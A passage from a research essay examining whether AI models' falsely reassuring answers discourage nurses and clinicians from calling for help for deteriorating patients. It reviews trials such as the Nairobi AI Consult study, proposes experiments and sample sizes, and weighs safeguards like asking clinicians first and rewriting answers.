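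Clinicians know more than these participants, and the models date from 2024, but one result is still useful for the ward. The models' accuracy when tested alone did not predict how well people did with them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Users can presumably leave out wrong advice too. Tests of what an assistant writes, like those of ChatGPT Health, therefore don't show what its users will do.

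### A green light in Nairobi

There is one large randomised trial of a language model advising clinicians about real patients in primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and see patients without a doctor, type their notes into a computer. AI Consult checks the notes as they type, without being prompted, and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns, with written advice. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

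Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial was big enough to detect a halving of failures but not effects much smaller than that, so it could have missed a modest benefit or a slight harm. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital. Detecting a modest difference in events that rare would have required more than 100,000 patients.

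An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician surveyed said it had improved their care. The randomised trial also found better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but no clear difference in patient outcomes.

The trial provides little evidence on referral, which is how clinicians escalate care in a clinic. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan by the health organisation that sponsored the trial, said the trial would determine whether the tool influenced decisions to refer patients for more advanced care. The trial paper reports only referrals to nutritionists, for young children assessed for malnutrition. Officers referred 44 of 130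 such children with the tool (34%) and 35 of 120 without it (29%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment failure included both missed referrals and unplanned moves to higher-level care, so the combined figure doesn't show whether officers referred more or fewer patients with the tool. The researchers also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival.

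The tool prompted some referrals. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow box in the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. If the box had been green, he presumably would have gone home and the case would not have been reported.

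However, officers with AI Consult classed fewer adults as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% against 54%), a statistically significant difference. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had moved some of these people into the group with known diabetes, which would be an improvement. The tool might also have made officers less likely to flag a risk. The trial measured many outcomes, so one small difference could be due to chance, and screening for diabetes is very different from responding to a patient who is rapidly deteriorating.

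To see how officers responded to warnings, the researchers had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 92% of the advice behind the alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers often departed from this advice, following it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel thought their decisions were unjustified 72% of the time.

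That result counts against the view that AI leads to more escalation, which depends on clinicians acting on good warnings. It counts much less against the view that reassuring answers reduce escalation. Ignoring a red alert and believing a green one both avoid extra work, so an officer with a full waiting room could do both, and would then refer fewer patients than one who always followed the tool. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show whether any officer did both.

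### Which way the advice leans

A field experiment at a Chinese hospital shows that when AI advice to patients favours some kinds of care over others, doctors' decisions can shift in the same direction. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomised patients' access to a chatbot before an outpatient visit. In the conversation logs, the chatbot routinely warned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, but recommended diagnostic tests without similar warnings. Doctors prescribed less medicine and ordered more tests for patients with access. The effects were stronger among doctors who were receptive to what patients said and among those who usually prescribed heavily.

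The advice reached these doctors through patients and still changed what they did. By analogy, an assistant that tended to recommend calling for help might increase calls, and one that tended to recommend waiting might reduce them, even if no single answer was obviously wrong. The psychiatric chatbots described earlier leaned heavily towards urgency, while ChatGPT Health in January leaned towards waiting in its two clear emergencies, so AI tools may not all lean the same way.

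The analogy is limited because a doctor loses little by agreeing to an outpatient's request for a test, whereas a nurse who calls at night faces the social difficulties described earlier. Advice to test was easy to follow in those consultations, and on a ward, advice to wait would be easier to follow than advice to call.

The Kenyan data may eventually let researchers study reassurance itself more closely. Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the officers' notes, along with the tool's advice, the colour it showed and the patients' outcomes, within a year of publication. Other researchers could then find patients who got a green light and later came back sicker, and check whether their notes had contained a warning sign. There won't be many such patients, since treatment failed for only 102 people in the AI group.

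## How to measure the effect

The Kenyan records provide only limited evidence about the effect of reassurance, because green lights were not assigned at random. An experiment in which researchers randomly assign the answer each clinician sees would provide better evidence. Nobody has carried out the design proposed below, but most of its parts come from published experiments.

### The difference in calls

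The main measure is how often clinicians escalate truly deteriorating cases after a reassuring answer, compared with a neutral answer or no answer. If clinicians escalate 80% of these cases after a neutral answer and 70% after a reassuring one, reassurance has lowered escalation by 10 percentage points.

To isolate the effect of reassurance, the experiment needs to compare reassuring answers with neutral ones. A neutral answer might list common causes of fast breathing after bowel surgery in alphabetical order, without judging how worrying the patient's measurements are. This comparison removes the other effects of using an assistant. Typing in the measurements may make a nurse think harder about them, for example, and even a neutral list reminds her of causes such as pneumonia. A hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant would want those effects included, so comparing reassuring answers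 with no answer is closer to what it needs.

Researchers also have to know which patients are deteriorating. They can't judge this from outcomes alone, because some patients recover from an illness that warranted a call and others collapse from something nobody could have foreseen. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, a study of 216 general practitioners and 44 written cases of possible cancer, used a guideline instead. Referral was correct if the patient's estimated risk of cancer was above 3%, whether or not the patient turned out to have it. On a ward, though, a standard based on the early warning score would miss patients who get worse while their score stays low.

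A panel of nurses and doctors could judge real cases from old records, seeing only what ward staff knew at the time. A case would count as deteriorating if the panel thought a call for help was due and the patient later needed emergency treatment, and as stable if neither was true. The remaining cases are probably much like the ones nurses ask about most, so they should be analysed separately rather than discarded. The dispute over ChatGPT Health was largely about one patient with asthma, so the set should also be large, perhaps 40 patients divided at random among the clinicians.

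About half of the patients should be stable. Otherwise a nurse who called about everyone would get a perfect score, and reassurance that spared doctors needless calls would get no credit.

### Wrong content and calm tone

The experiment should vary an answer's accuracy separately from how reassuring it is, because a correct answer can be reassuring and a wrong one can be alarming or neutral. Suppose the woman in the invented example has pneumonia and the nurse asks about her at two o'clock.

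| | Plain tone | Calm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content | The chance of pneumonia is about 30%. Call the on-call doctor now. | Nights like this can be worrying, and you did well to check. The chance of pneumonia is about 30%. Call the on-call doctor now. |
| Wrong content | The chance of pneumonia is about 5%. Repeat the measurements in two hours. | Nights like this can be worrying, and you did well to check. The chance of pneumonia is about 5%. Repeat the measurements in two hours. |

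The calm versions add no medical claim, so if fewer nurses call after reading them, the tone is the cause. For a stable patient, the labels swap because the advice to wait is correct. A few clinicians outside the experiment should first rate how the answers sound, because members of the public surveyed by Denecke and Gabarron heard confidence even in wording meant to be tentative.

Another group would get the wrong, reassuring answer presented as coming from the nurse in charge, the same check suggested earlier for the trial by Qazi and colleagues. This check can't show whether asking an AI is worse than asking a colleague, because a real colleague would discuss the case. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, which describes an experiment on wrong advice, notes that physicians usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague and discussing it.

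A study can test the same clinicians with and without AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each worked through four to six cases, one of which, chosen at random, came without AI advice. One result comes fairly close to false reassurance. When the AI wrongly advised against a good treatment plan, the share of physicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. When it only listed options to consider, more physicians chose the listed plans, whether good (29.7% to 57.2%) or poor (1.8% to 17.8%), and the two increases did not differ significantly. Choosing among treatments is very different from deciding whether to phone a doctor at night, but the same method would work for both.

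### The withdrawal rate

A difference between groups does not reveal who changed their mind. To find out, researchers can ask each clinician for a plan before the answer appears and again afterwards. The withdrawal rate is the share who drop the plan after seeing the AI answer, among clinicians who meant to escalate a truly deteriorating case:

withdrawal rate = meant to call, then did not ÷ all who meant to call

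The experiment by Chanda and colleagues measured a comparable rate on exam questions. Physicians abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers (35%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 49%) when the assistant's answer was wrong. That rate isn't a forecast for wards, where escalating a concern involves more than selecting an answer.

Some clinicians would drop a plan to escalate after thinking again, even without seeing an AI answer. A control group should therefore state their plan twice with no answer in between. If 5% of that group withdraw a planned call, and 20% of clinicians who see a reassuring answer do, the answer accounts for only 15 of those 20 percentage points.

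Answers can also add calls. Let *p* be the share of clinicians who planned to call about a deteriorating patient, *w* the withdrawal rate, and *a* the share of the others who decide to call after all. Then:

share who call in the end = *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar calculation to test whether people do badly with AI because they take too little advice or because they can't tell good advice from bad. With *p* at 80%, *w* at 20% and *a* at 30%, the share who call is 64% + 6% = 70%. The share falls by only 10 points because 6 in every 100 clinicians add a call, while 16 give up a call they were right to plan.

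The withdrawal rate can miss some of the effect of reassurance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which sorts decisions in much the same way, points out that we can't infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a nurse already thought the patient was just in pain and the assistant agrees, she has no planned call to withdraw. Without the assistant, though, she might have kept worrying and called later. To detect this, the experiment has to follow her beyond a single decision.

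### Asking first may protect judgement

Asking a nurse for her plan may change what she does next. She has to weigh the case herself before the assistant offers an explanation, and she may be reluctant to reverse a decision she has already stated. The withdrawal rate would then be lower than on a real ward, where nobody asks for her plan first.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when clinicians see an AI's findings. Of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs, eleven saw the AI's findings immediately and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the readings in the first group included it, compared with 65% in the second. The second group revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. Measuring only those revisions would have suggested that the AI had little influence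 on either group.

A later study of nearly 800 people found a similar effect of order in skin diagnosis. Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also make them less likely to seek help. Fogliato and colleagues let the radiologists mark findings on which they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's answer first wanted a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. Perhaps the disagreement unsettled people who had not yet committed to an answer. The standard errors are 7 and 6 points, so the difference may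 be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a nurse who has stated a plan will be more willing to ask for help.

Answering before consulting the AI does not always lead to better decisions either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 physicians to consult an AI before or after making their own assessment. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was good, so its influence mostly helped.

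The proposed experiment therefore needs some groups that aren't asked for a plan. In a Solomon four-group design, as researchers call this, some participants get the intervention and others don't, and only some in each group answer questions beforehand.

| | Asked for a plan first | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring answer | Gives the withdrawal rate | Closest to the ward |
| Neutral answer | Comparison for those asked | Comparison for those not asked |

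If reassurance lowers calls by 10 points among clinicians who weren't asked for a plan and by 3 among those who stated one, then asking for a plan protected their judgement. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, recommend such an elaborate design only where several signs suggest that measuring people will seriously bias the result. They are particularly concerned about brief interventions, because participants may spend longer on the researchers' questions than on the intervention itself. That concern applies to an AI answer that takes ten seconds to read.

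The clinician should record the plan on a separate form, because an assistant that sees the plan may repeat it. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on the physician's answers anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave models the same cases with an expert's assessment, a poor one or none, and found that clinician input could lead them to accurate or harmful recommendations.

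### Worse judgement or greater reluctance

Suppose reassuring answers lower the share of sick patients clinicians call about from 80% to 70%, and the share of stable patients from 30% to 20%. Clinicians may have become worse at telling the two groups apart, or they may need more evidence before they call about anyone. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each change.

Signal detection theory assumes that each patient produces some evidence for calling, that sick patients produce more on average, and that the clinician calls when the evidence passes a personal cut-off, the criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sick patients and one for the rest. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between their peaks. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so it is negative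 for a clinician who calls readily and positive for one who is reluctant to call.

*d′* = z(calls about sick patients) − z(calls about stable patients)

*c* = −½ × [z(calls about sick patients) + z(calls about stable patients)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the center of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 30% becomes −0.52. Before the reassuring answers, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.52, which is about 1.37 using unrounded values, and *c* is −0.16. Afterwards, *d′* is still 1.37, but *c* is +0.16. Clinicians still tell sick from stable patients as well as before, but they are more reluctant to call.

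| | Sick patients called about | Stable patients called about | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answer | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Reassurance makes clinicians reluctant | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Reassurance only clouds their judgement | 70% | 42% | 0.73 | −0.16 |

Sick patients lose the same number of calls in both of the lower rows, so an experiment without stable patients could not tell these outcomes apart. The invented figures are not far-fetched. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, had 45 emergency physicians decide which simulated injured patients to transfer to a bigger hospital. They transferred 84% of the severely injured and 37% of the others, which gives a *d′* of about 1.33 by the formula above. (Mohan and colleagues calculate it from log-odds, so their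 own published values are on a different scale.)

Greater reluctance to escalate isn't always harmful. As *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains, a higher criterion for referral reduces both correct and needless referrals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, and a missed case is as bad as nine needless calls, as before. If nurses go from calling about 80% of sick patients and 30% of well ones to 70% and 20%, they miss 20 more sick patients, equivalent to 180 needless calls, and avoid only 80 needless calls. If only 50 of the 1,000 are sick, they miss five more, equivalent to 45 needless calls, and avoid 95. The same change in behaviour therefore does harm among patients the nurses are worried about, many of whom are sick, but is beneficial when nearly all the patients are well.

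Researchers can't tell from the calls alone which of two possible causes changed *c*. Reassurance might make every patient seem a little safer, or it might leave the nurse's estimate of the danger unchanged but make her less willing to act on it, because a doctor could ask why she ignored the assistant. Either would move *c* from −0.16 to +0.16. Researchers should therefore ask clinicians, after the decision, how likely they think it is that the patient is deteriorating. If nurses in both groups put the risk at 15% but fewer of them call after a reassuring answer, the answer has made them less willing to call without changing their estimate of the risk.

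### How many clinicians

The number of responses needed in each group to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success.

About 290 responses per group would be enough if each came from a different clinician. But some clinicians escalate nearly every case and others hardly any, so six responses from one clinician provide less information than six from different clinicians. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's responses are. If it is 0.1 and each clinician judges six deteriorating cases, the required number of responses grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, to about 435 per group, or 73 clinicians. An experiment with three groups, shown reassuring answers, neutral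 answers or no answers, would need 219 clinicians.

Clinicians don't always finish all their cases. Everett and colleagues offered physicians up to six cases in an hour and got 254 usable cases from 70 physicians, an average of fewer than four each. With four deteriorating cases per clinician, each group would need about 95 clinicians. Everett and colleagues also calculated their sample size by case instead of by physician, which can make a study appear to have more statistical power than it does, although their analysis did allow for differences between physicians.

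Giving each clinician six wrong answers creates a harder problem. If the assistant were wrong about every deteriorating patient, clinicians would soon notice and stop trusting it, and the experiment would underestimate the effect of a usually reliable assistant. With only two wrong answers per clinician, as in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, the number of responses needed rises from 290 to 319, and each group needs 160 people. The extra recruits are probably worth it, since the experiment is largely about trust in a usually reliable assistant.

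Smaller effects take far more responses to detect. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 responses per group, even if every response comes from a different person. Tone may well have an effect of that size or less, so a first experiment might provide only a rough estimate. Testing whether asking for a plan changes the effect of reassurance also takes many responses, because it means comparing two differences. Each of the four groups would have to be about twice as large as the groups needed to detect a single difference of the same size.

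If 73 clinicians per group showed no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 6.5 points on either side of zero. That would rule out the 10-point fall but not a 5-point one.

### Scripted tests and a simulated ward

The experiment with written answers shows how clinicians respond to false reassurance, but not how often a real assistant would give it. Scripted tests of the model should come first. Researchers would give the assistant the invented patient's measurements from 10 p.m., 2 a.m. and 4:30 a.m., and note when it first advised a call. They would repeat this many times with many patients, and vary the nurse's wording from a bare list of numbers to "could this just be pain?" *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) and the replication of the ChatGPT Health study show how sensitive results are to the test format. The assistant should therefore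 answer in free text, and researchers should separately categorize answers that put off the decision until more information is available.

The next stage is a simulated ward, where a nurse or junior doctor looks after several patients for part of a night. To call for help, participants have to phone someone who answers and explain the case to them, not just tell the researchers, as in the simulation by Festor and colleagues.

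Mohan and colleagues compared physicians' decisions in a simulation with the same physicians' hospital records. How readily a physician transferred simulated patients was not clearly related to how readily they transferred real ones (correlation 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.51). In practice, the physicians saw a median of nine severely injured patients a year and transferred a median of two, a far lower rate than the 84% in the simulation. Discrimination was moderately correlated between the two settings (0.46), but only among physicians who saw at least ten such patients a year. One explanation Mohan and colleagues offer is that the simulation made transferring a patient too easy.

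Calling is artificially easy in a quick on-screen exercise, so if reassurance mainly makes clinicians more reluctant to call, the exercise would be weakest at measuring that effect. Random assignment helps because calling is equally easy in every group. But it may be so easy that participants would call whatever the AI answered, and the exercise would then miss the effect.

The person on the phone should follow a script that is friendly for half of the participants and curt for the rest. Researchers should also vary the number of patients. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure increased the weight people gave to an AI's estimate, so on a busy night clinicians might be both more influenced by the AI's answer and more tempted not to call.

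How soon a nurse calls a doctor matters as much as whether the nurse calls at all. Suppose 90% of nurses in both groups have called by 4:30, but 60% had called by 2:30 after a neutral answer and only 40% after a reassuring one. Counting the calls at the end would show no effect, even though a fifth of the patients had waited up to two hours longer for a doctor. The patients' measurements should therefore keep changing whatever the nurse does, and the analysis should compare the share of nurses in each group who have called by each point in the night.

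### Switching the assistant on in stages

Hospitals can measure the effect on real patients by randomising when they introduce an assistant. A simulation cannot show this effect, and no one could ethically give false reassurance about real patients on purpose. The VITAL-MD trial, described by Kim and colleagues, introduced its risk score this way. A new hospital switched every 2.4 months, in random order, with a seven-day gap so that most patients admitted under the old arrangement could go home first. Each hospital is compared with itself before and after the switch, and hospitals that have not yet switched show what was changing anyway.

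Randomising whole hospitals takes more patients than randomising individuals. VITAL-MD was designed to detect a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0% of high-risk patients. By the formula used above, randomising individual patients would take about 2,200 of them, whereas the trial needed 7,002. Its planners assumed an intraclass correlation of only 0.01, but even a correlation that small greatly increases the required sample size when 350 patients share a hospital and a period.

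Before each switch, the trial's software calculated risk scores but hid them from staff, so researchers could later identify comparable patients from before and after the switch. An assistant that only answers questions leaves no such record from the earlier period, because staff weren't using it yet. Researchers could give it the earlier patients' charts afterwards, but they would have to guess what a nurse would have typed.

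After the switch, the hospital would link three sets of records for every patient: the timestamped questions and answers, the calls to doctors and emergency teams, and the outcomes. The calls are the hardest to get because phone systems and pagers record only some of them, and miss requests made in person, such as when a nurse stops a doctor in the corridor.

The outcomes should include some that don't depend on staff taking measurements, such as cardiac arrests, deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care. A reassured nurse may check the patient less often, so the chart will contain fewer abnormal readings and appear to show fewer missed calls for help.

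Harm also needs monitoring during the rollout. VITAL-MD's monitoring board was to hold a special review if cardiac arrests rose more than 50% above the rate in the same months of earlier years. That check is not sensitive enough to detect harm from false reassurance, which might affect a handful of patients among thousands. A clinician should also read the log whenever a patient has an emergency within, say, 12 hours of a question to the assistant about them.

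*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first studies of such systems in real care. It covers the intended users, how the system fits into patients' care, safety and human factors. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of later trials and CONSORT-AI covers their final reports, including an analysis of errors. Here, the published analysis should include every case in which a clinician dropped a plan to call for help about a deteriorating patient, with the question put to the AI, its answer and the exact version of the model.

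### What the logs can hide

If a hospital uses its logs to compare patients whose nurses consulted the assistant with patients whose nurses did not, the result could be badly wrong, because clinicians ask about patients who already worry them. The trainee GPs in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, for instance, often turned to language models when a case was ambiguous.

Suppose an assistant has no effect, and 1,000 of 10,000 patients worry their nurse. She escalates about 40% of those cases and about 2% of the rest.

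| | Nurse asked the assistant | Nurse did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying patients | 600, with 240 calls | 400, with 160 calls |
| Other patients | 100, with 2 calls | 8,900, with 178 calls |
| All patients | 700, with 242 calls (35%) | 9,300, with 338 calls (4%) |

Calls appear to be almost ten times as common when nurses use the assistant, although it had no effect on them. Even if its answers had prevented a quarter of the calls in the left-hand column, the rate there would be 26%, and the assistant would still seem to make calls much more likely.

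The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A nurse who finds a patient grey and gasping calls at once, without asking the assistant. Among patients with very high scores, those she did ask about may have looked less ill, so she would call about them less often whatever the assistant replied. Comparing reassuring answers with warnings is also unreliable, because a decent assistant reassures mostly about patients who are well. We would expect fewer calls after reassurance even if every nurse ignored it.

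A fairer analysis compares all deteriorating patients before and after the randomly timed switch, whether or not anyone asked the assistant about them. But this dilutes the effect. If nurses consult the assistant about one in five deteriorating patients, and its answers lower the call rate for those patients by 10 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 2 points, say from 80% to 78%. Detecting that would take about 6,500 deteriorating patients in each period, before allowing for similarities among patients in the same hospital.

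If a hospital already collected nurses' worry ratings every shift, as the Mayo Clinic units did, analysts could compare patients who had worried their nurses equally before anyone consulted the assistant. They could also study updates that change how readily the model recommends a call, because the update dates are unrelated to how ill the patients are. If calls about deteriorating patients fall in the same week that an update makes the assistant recommend them less readily, at several hospitals with different update dates, that would be fairly strong evidence of an effect, provided that nurses kept asking about the same kinds of patients.

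### Which results would support which view

Researchers should state in advance which results would count for and against each view, because people on every side could find some support in a large enough set of results.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Wrong, reassuring answers lower calls about deteriorating patients well below the neutral group, and clinicians' estimates of the risk fall too | Reassurance suppresses escalation |
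| Clinicians act on warnings and mostly keep their own plans when the assistant reassures them | AI support increases escalation |
| Answers change estimates of the risk but hardly change calls, while a curt doctor or a heavier workload changes calls a lot | Hierarchy and workload matter more |

The first two views could both be right about how clinicians behave and still differ on the total effect, which also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose nurses ask about 1,000 deteriorating patients, and call for help in about 80% of cases after a neutral answer, 70% after false reassurance and 85% after a warning. If scripted tests show that the assistant falsely reassures nurses about 100 of these patients and warns them about the rest, its answers prevent 10 calls and add 45, compared with neutral answers. If it falsely reassures them about 500, its answers prevent 50 calls and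 add 25. Calls therefore rise by 35 in the first case and fall by 25 in the second, even though nurses respond to each type of answer in the same way.

The simulated ward could also show that two views are both right. If reassurance barely matters when the doctor on the phone is friendly but stops many calls when the doctor is curt, then how much harm the answer can do depends on hierarchy. The earlier model of the nurse's threshold predicts this pattern for patients she thinks are at fairly high risk. And if false reassurance from the nurse in charge suppresses calls as much as false reassurance from the assistant does, then the effect is not specific to AI.

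A small effect would be the hardest to interpret. If escalation fell by 2 points in the simulation, the fall might be chance, or it might be a real effect that was smaller because the patient was a mannequin and the person answering the phone was polite. The hospital rollout could then show whether deaths or emergencies had risen substantially, but probably not whether clinicians had failed to call for help for a few patients in every thousand.

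## Ways to keep AI answers from discouraging a call for help

A hospital introducing an AI assistant can decide when staff see its answer, how the answer is written, and which calls it must never advise against. None of the studies behind these safeguards measured whether an AI assistant's answers changed how often ward staff called for help, so the case for each is partly inference. Each also has a drawback, usually added time or extra calls.

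### Asking the clinician first

The simplest safeguard is for the software to ask the nurse, before it shows its answer, whether she would call someone about this patient now. That way, she judges the case for herself first.

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives little reason to insist that physicians answer before seeing the AI's analysis. Physicians averaged 75% with their usual resources, 85% when they saw the analysis first and 82% when they answered first. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between the two orders, and the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

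A Columbia-led study of skin diagnosis supports asking clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians each diagnose 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. They called a physician "deferential" if the AI was also right in every case the physician got right. When a language model explained the AI's suggestion in prose, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the suggestion before giving their own diagnosis than if they saw it afterwards.

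That 19-point figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The study divided its physicians among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The measure also doesn't distinguish physicians who deferred to the AI from those who simply found the cases hard. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong on two or three photographs per physician. A physician who ignored the AI completely would still have missed all of those about three-quarters of the time, and so been counted as deferential. The finding that wrong suggestions barely hurt these physicians is also weaker because they had little accuracy to lose.

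Both studies found that the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Their recommendations differ mainly because they were looking for different things. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI averaged 87% on its own, so physicians usually gained by following it. Xu and colleagues focused on cases where the AI was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital worried about false reassurance has more reason to follow Xu and colleagues, unless it knows that its AI assistant is better than its nurses at judging the patients they ask about.

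Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's analysis is only a partial safeguard. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first then saw the AI's analysis, after which their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

It also takes time. Those physicians spent about a minute longer on each case, although the difference was not statistically significant. The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's next steps included all of the physician's in 52% of cases when the physician had gone first, and in 24% when the AI had. The text sent to the model should therefore leave out the nurse's plan, as in the proposed experiment. A nurse who has already answered "no" may also stick to that answer even after a good warning.

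Xu and colleagues suggest another use for the first answer, which is to request a second human opinion whenever the AI substantially changes someone's assessment. On a ward, a nurse who had planned to call and then changed her mind would have to speak to the nurse in charge before deciding not to call. This would take up a colleague's time only in such cases. The check would fail if nurses learned to answer "no" at the start to avoid the conversation.

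### Rewriting a reassuring answer

Suppose the nurse in the invented example enters the two o'clock measurements and the assistant replies:

> These readings are only mildly abnormal. Pain and shallow breathing are common after bowel surgery, so there is no cause for concern at this stage. Check that her pain relief is adequate and repeat the measurements in two hours.

A safer version might read:

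> Call the on-call doctor now. Her early warning score is 4, and your hospital's protocol requires a medical assessment at that score. Her breathing rate has risen from 16 to 22 in four hours. Pain could explain this, but so could pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or a leak from the join in her bowel, and these measurements aren't enough to tell which it is. You haven't entered a pain score, her urine output or any findings from her chest and abdomen. Call again at once if her breathing rate goes above 24, she becomes confused or you become more worried.

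The original answer draws a conclusion about this patient from what is true of most patients after bowel surgery, without the information to support it. The revision draws no overall conclusion. It puts the action first, in case the clinician reads only one line, and lists the missing information. It also includes a rule she can quote to the doctor, as the Philadelphia nurses did with a score of 9.

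The assistant needs the earlier readings and the local protocol to write the second answer. The UK rules don't require a call at this score, so the second sentence would be false in a British hospital. The answer there would have to give the trend as the reason to tell the doctor.

The revision is also more than twice as long, and if every slightly fast pulse produced a list of dangerous causes, nurses would soon skip the list. Naming a limit can also discourage a call, because a nurse whose patient looks grey but is breathing 24 times a minute might decide that the condition for calling again hasn't been met. The last few words of the answer are meant to cover that case.

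Denecke and Gabarron recommend much the same approach, with explicit statements of uncertainty, symptom-specific warnings and automatic escalation for danger signs. They did not test these recommendations. Some indirect evidence supports leaving out the paragraph on why a sign is probably harmless. In the study by Xu and colleagues, when the AI was wrong about whether a mole was cancerous, members of the public lost 14.6 points of accuracy if they saw only its prediction and confidence, and 21.1 points if they also read a fluent explanation. The physicians did not show that pattern.

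### When the assistant withholds a judgement

An experiment with hospital clinicians suggests that an assistant can do harm by saying what it has not assessed. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians nine written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease.

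Clinicians had no AI help on the first three cases. On the other six, a randomly chosen half saw the AI's estimates for all three conditions, including the wrong ones. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong estimate and a few right ones. The results below are for those conditions.

| | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 40% |
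| Wrong estimate shown | 41% | 55% |
| Estimate withheld | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians missed as many treatments when the AI gave no estimate for a condition as when it gave a wrong one, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld estimate did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

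Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the estimates still shown may have brought the other diagnoses to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain part of the rise from 31%. It can't explain why withholding an estimate did no better than showing a wrong one, because the researchers randomised that comparison. The share of missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the rest. This is weak evidence that practice solves the problem, because the two groups also differed in age and profession.

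If the same thing happens on wards, an answer that discusses pain and adds "pneumonia not assessed" could make a nurse less worried about pneumonia. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI's answers should sometimes include the warning "You should not rely heavily on this answer". On this evidence, the next sentence should give the nurse the right person or team to call.

### Disclaimers and official guidance

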